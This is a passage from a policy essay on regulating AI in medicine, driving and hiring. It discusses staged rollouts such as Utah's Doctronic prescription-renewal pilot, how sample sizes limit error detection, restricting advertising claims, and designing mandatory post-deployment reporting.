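The last row matches Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, in which doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Checking 100 patients is enough to catch a common mistake but not a rare one. Smaller groups get less protection because fewer of their members are checked. If 50 of the first 500 acne patients have dark skin and the AI makes no serious errors with them, its error rate for such patients could still be almost 6%.

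These reviews also treat doctors' judgement as the right answer. Before its pilot, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Deseret News (2026). Like the figure for Franglen's program, this one measures how often the system agrees with the people it learned from or replaces. If most doctors underestimate how severe acne is on dark skin, an AI that makes the same mistake will pass every stage.

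The first results from Doctronic's pilot have the same limit. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewing prescriptions in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The doctors who reviewed its recommendations mostly agreed with them, but some may have been swayed by seeing them, as participants in the experiments on AI advice were.

A few changes would turn such a pilot into a test for inherited faults. Some of the reviewing doctors could decide before seeing the AI's answer. Reviewers could follow up a sample of patients to see whether their skin improved, which would test the doctors' judgement as well. The size of each stage could depend on the error rate the regulator will accept. Showing a rate below 0.1%, for example, takes about 3,000 patients without an error. The regulator could also add patients from groups the fault is likely to affect, and send the system back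 a stage after a major update.

A staged rollout suits driving for the same reason. If the cars of uncertain safety in the earlier example did 1% of the driving instead of all of it, being 20% more dangerous would add 2 deaths a year instead of 200. A fleet that small couldn't show a 10% difference in deaths, but it would soon show how often the cars speed or pass stopped school buses.

### Restricting the claim instead of the system

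A regulator that can't justify delaying a product can still stop its maker from advertising an unproven benefit. This avoids deaths caused by delay, and it makes people less likely to trust the product too much because of a false promise. It also gives developers a reason to test for the benefit, because they can advertise a good result. Germany addressed both the advertising and the product when it asked Tesla to rename its driving system and limit the system's speeding.

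The main weakness of limiting developers' claims is that people often believe a machine is neutral without any advertising, as many participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Job applicants and emergency patients may never see the claims, since employers and hospitals buy the software. A limit on claims protects the buyer first, and protects the people the software is used to assess only if the buyer cares about the evidence.

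Investors, regulators and hospital managers decide whether to replace people with a system, and they often base that decision on a promised improvement. Claims made to them therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as public advertisements.

### Reporting after deployment

Mandatory reporting is the usual substitute for proof before deployment. Its value depends on whether the reports contain enough information to calculate a rate. American crash reports don't, because they leave out mileage. Similarly, an employer that reports how many women its software rejected also needs to report how many applied, and ideally how well qualified they were.

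Utah's agreement with Nolla provides for reports to the state and lets state-approved auditors check the results on anonymised data. New York relies mostly on complaints, which work poorly for hiring. An applicant who gets no interview doesn't see who else applied or how the software scored them, and so has little basis for a complaint. City inspectors could instead send paired applications to employers that use hiring software, as researchers do.

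The regulator should also decide in advance what happens when a report shows bad results. An employer in New York can publish a bad impact ratio year after year without breaking the audit law. A rule could require an explanation and a new audit if the ratio falls below a set level, and require the employer to suspend the tool if paired tests confirm that it treats equally qualified people differently. If the limits are set before the first report arrives, it is harder for a company to argue that its own result is close enough.
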